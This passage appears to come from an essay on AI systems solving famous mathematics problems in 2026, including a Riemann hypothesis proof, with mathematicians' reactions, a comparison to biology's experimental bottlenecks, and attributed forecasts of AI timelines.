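Coordination mattered less than it would in a large engineering project. A model can work on 4,000 separate problems at once, and failure on one doesn't delay the others. The October results used too little computing to have involved large teams of agents, and most needed only one prompt. Even the 60 subagents used in August were few compared with the thousand that Anthropic used to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. So we can't infer from these successes whether a million AI mathematicians could build a single theory together.

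People had also chosen the problems, often decades earlier. Some of AI's first successes were on questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how another mathematician, Thomas Bloom (not the Nicholas Bloom who studied research productivity), collected them on a website. He hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Some of Erdős's statements were ambiguous, so Bloom also had to work out the most sensible version of each, and AI systems could start from the work he had done.

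Rising difficulty has had little visible effect on the pace so far, but six months is a short time. At the recent pace, the remaining 68 problems in the top 100 would be solved in about 13 months. They may well take longer, since people have presumably tried AI on many of them already. OpenAI's model also produced no published results on more than nine-tenths of the problems in October.

### What mathematicians think is missing

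Binder's count includes solved problems but not good questions or useful definitions. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, argued in a series of posts that people and AI are now mining good open problems like a non-renewable resource (Tao, 2026). Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but almost none of them would teach us anything. He compared this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water.

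If Tao is right, AI could use up in a few years a stock of questions that mathematicians took centuries to build. The pace of progress would then depend on how fast people or AI can produce good new questions. Solving old problems may help, since a new method often suggests what to ask next. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, similarly thinks that understanding is fundamentally about knowing what to ask (Fortune, 2026).

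David Bessis, a former research mathematician, thinks theorems were never the main product of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding". Bessis writes that his own second-best theorem takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. The achievement was finding the right concepts, which a count of theorems would not measure.

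Bessis published his essay in April, before most of the year's results, and his argument holds however many proofs there are. But it doesn't show that AI lacks concepts. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may contain new concepts that nobody has yet identified in the code. Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano, two of the mathematicians whose comments Torres collected, have already discussed what the proof's new ideas could make possible in number theory.

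For now, AI produces proofs much faster than people can absorb them. In August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that geometers can describe it consistently with complex numbers. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that it was in some sense the simplest shape for which geometers hadn't known the answer. Alpöge wrote the nearly 100-page paper with Claude, and Abouzaid found the writing very poor.

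The Riemann proof is even harder to read. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects people to need years to distil its ideas. Five days after the first release, people had released a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

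In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also explains why it matters whether people understand the results. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he was sure that mathematicians who understood all 372 papers could do new things with the ideas, some of them practical. He adds that AI could also take over understanding and applying the results, which would remove both the delay and people's central place in the subject.

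Others are more impressed by what AI has already done. Sauer called the two solutions that used his trick "deeply creative". Tim Santens, another contributor to the collection of reactions, had thought one of the October theorems was "complete science fiction". One person at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do.

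Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University compared a result on the equations of fluid flow to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. The comparison slightly understates what happened in 2026, because Deep Blue beat one person, while AI resolved more famous problems in half a year than the whole profession had in 34 years. Binder points out that people can keep competing with one another at games however strong the machines get, but a theorem stays proved, so every AI result leaves mathematicians with one less thing to discover.

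AI has passed the second threshold in mathematics for the rate of solving known problems, at least when it works with people. It hasn't yet passed the threshold for mathematics as a whole, because there is no comparable count of new questions and theories. Such a count would be hard to make in 2026, since mathematicians often take decades to see which concepts were fruitful.

### If the problems were biological

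Suppose a biology laboratory received 4,000 hypotheses from an AI system, and 372 of them were true, the same proportion as in OpenAI's October release. If the laboratory can run ten experiments at once and each takes a month, testing all the hypotheses would take about 33 years. Even if the AI could pick out the true ones in advance, confirming them would take just over three years.

The model can write a mathematical proof in Lean and check it on a computer, whereas testing a hypothesis in biology would require laboratory experiments. More copies of the model would produce more hypotheses and better reasons for preferring some of them, but the laboratory would still run only ten experiments a month.

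Biologists' results are also less certain than proofs. A failed experiment might mean that the hypothesis is false, or that somebody stored the cells at the wrong temperature. If the laboratory had to run every test three times to be sure, the 33 years would become 100. The Glasgow group needed two summers of visits from Moscow to repeat a single measurement of sapphire, and the original result was right.

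Biologists also rely on skills that they rarely write down. Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that their intuition for setting up a new experiment "feels like witchcraft" to him, much as mathematicians' connections between abstract objects seem like magic to biologists. AI has learned a good deal about making such connections from mathematicians' papers, but biologists' papers leave out more of what a newcomer would need.

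Some parts of biology are closer to mathematics. Where scientists already have plenty of data, as they do on protein shapes, AI can test many ideas on a computer. We should expect AI to speed up those parts first, and to outpace a whole field only where a computer can also do most of the checking.

### What mathematics implies for everything else

Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, told a meeting in North Carolina that many parts of science are "a combination of engineering plus mathematics", Axios reports. He therefore expects that within 12 months models could be once-in-a-generation scientists in some key fields. This is plausible for fields where the engineering is mostly software. In other fields, engineers have to build things and test whether they break, and progress in mathematics shortens only part of that work.

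Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change is how quickly AI went from struggling with mathematics to leading it.

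The year's results remove one argument for longer forecasts, which is that models can only recombine what people have already worked out and will stall on problems that need a new idea. The results are weaker evidence about AI research, which has quick feedback on some questions but no equivalent of Lean for checking whether an experiment was worth running. Epoch AI's November test showed that a model able to help prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics may still rely on its first attempt when nobody has told it what a good answer looks like.

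Ege Erdil has longer timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in late November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He and Matthew Barnett attribute much of economic growth to ordinary work. Most of that work has no automatic checker and no archive of papers explaining how to do it, which is a good reason not to expect AI to advance across the whole economy as fast as it has in mathematics.

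Patel and Erdil are partly forecasting different things, since AI could match the best experts in every field years before it takes over all the work people do. Both forecasts could be right if the gap between those two dates is long. In that case, AI would be superhuman at nearly every task many years before factories, laboratories and hospitals made full use of it.
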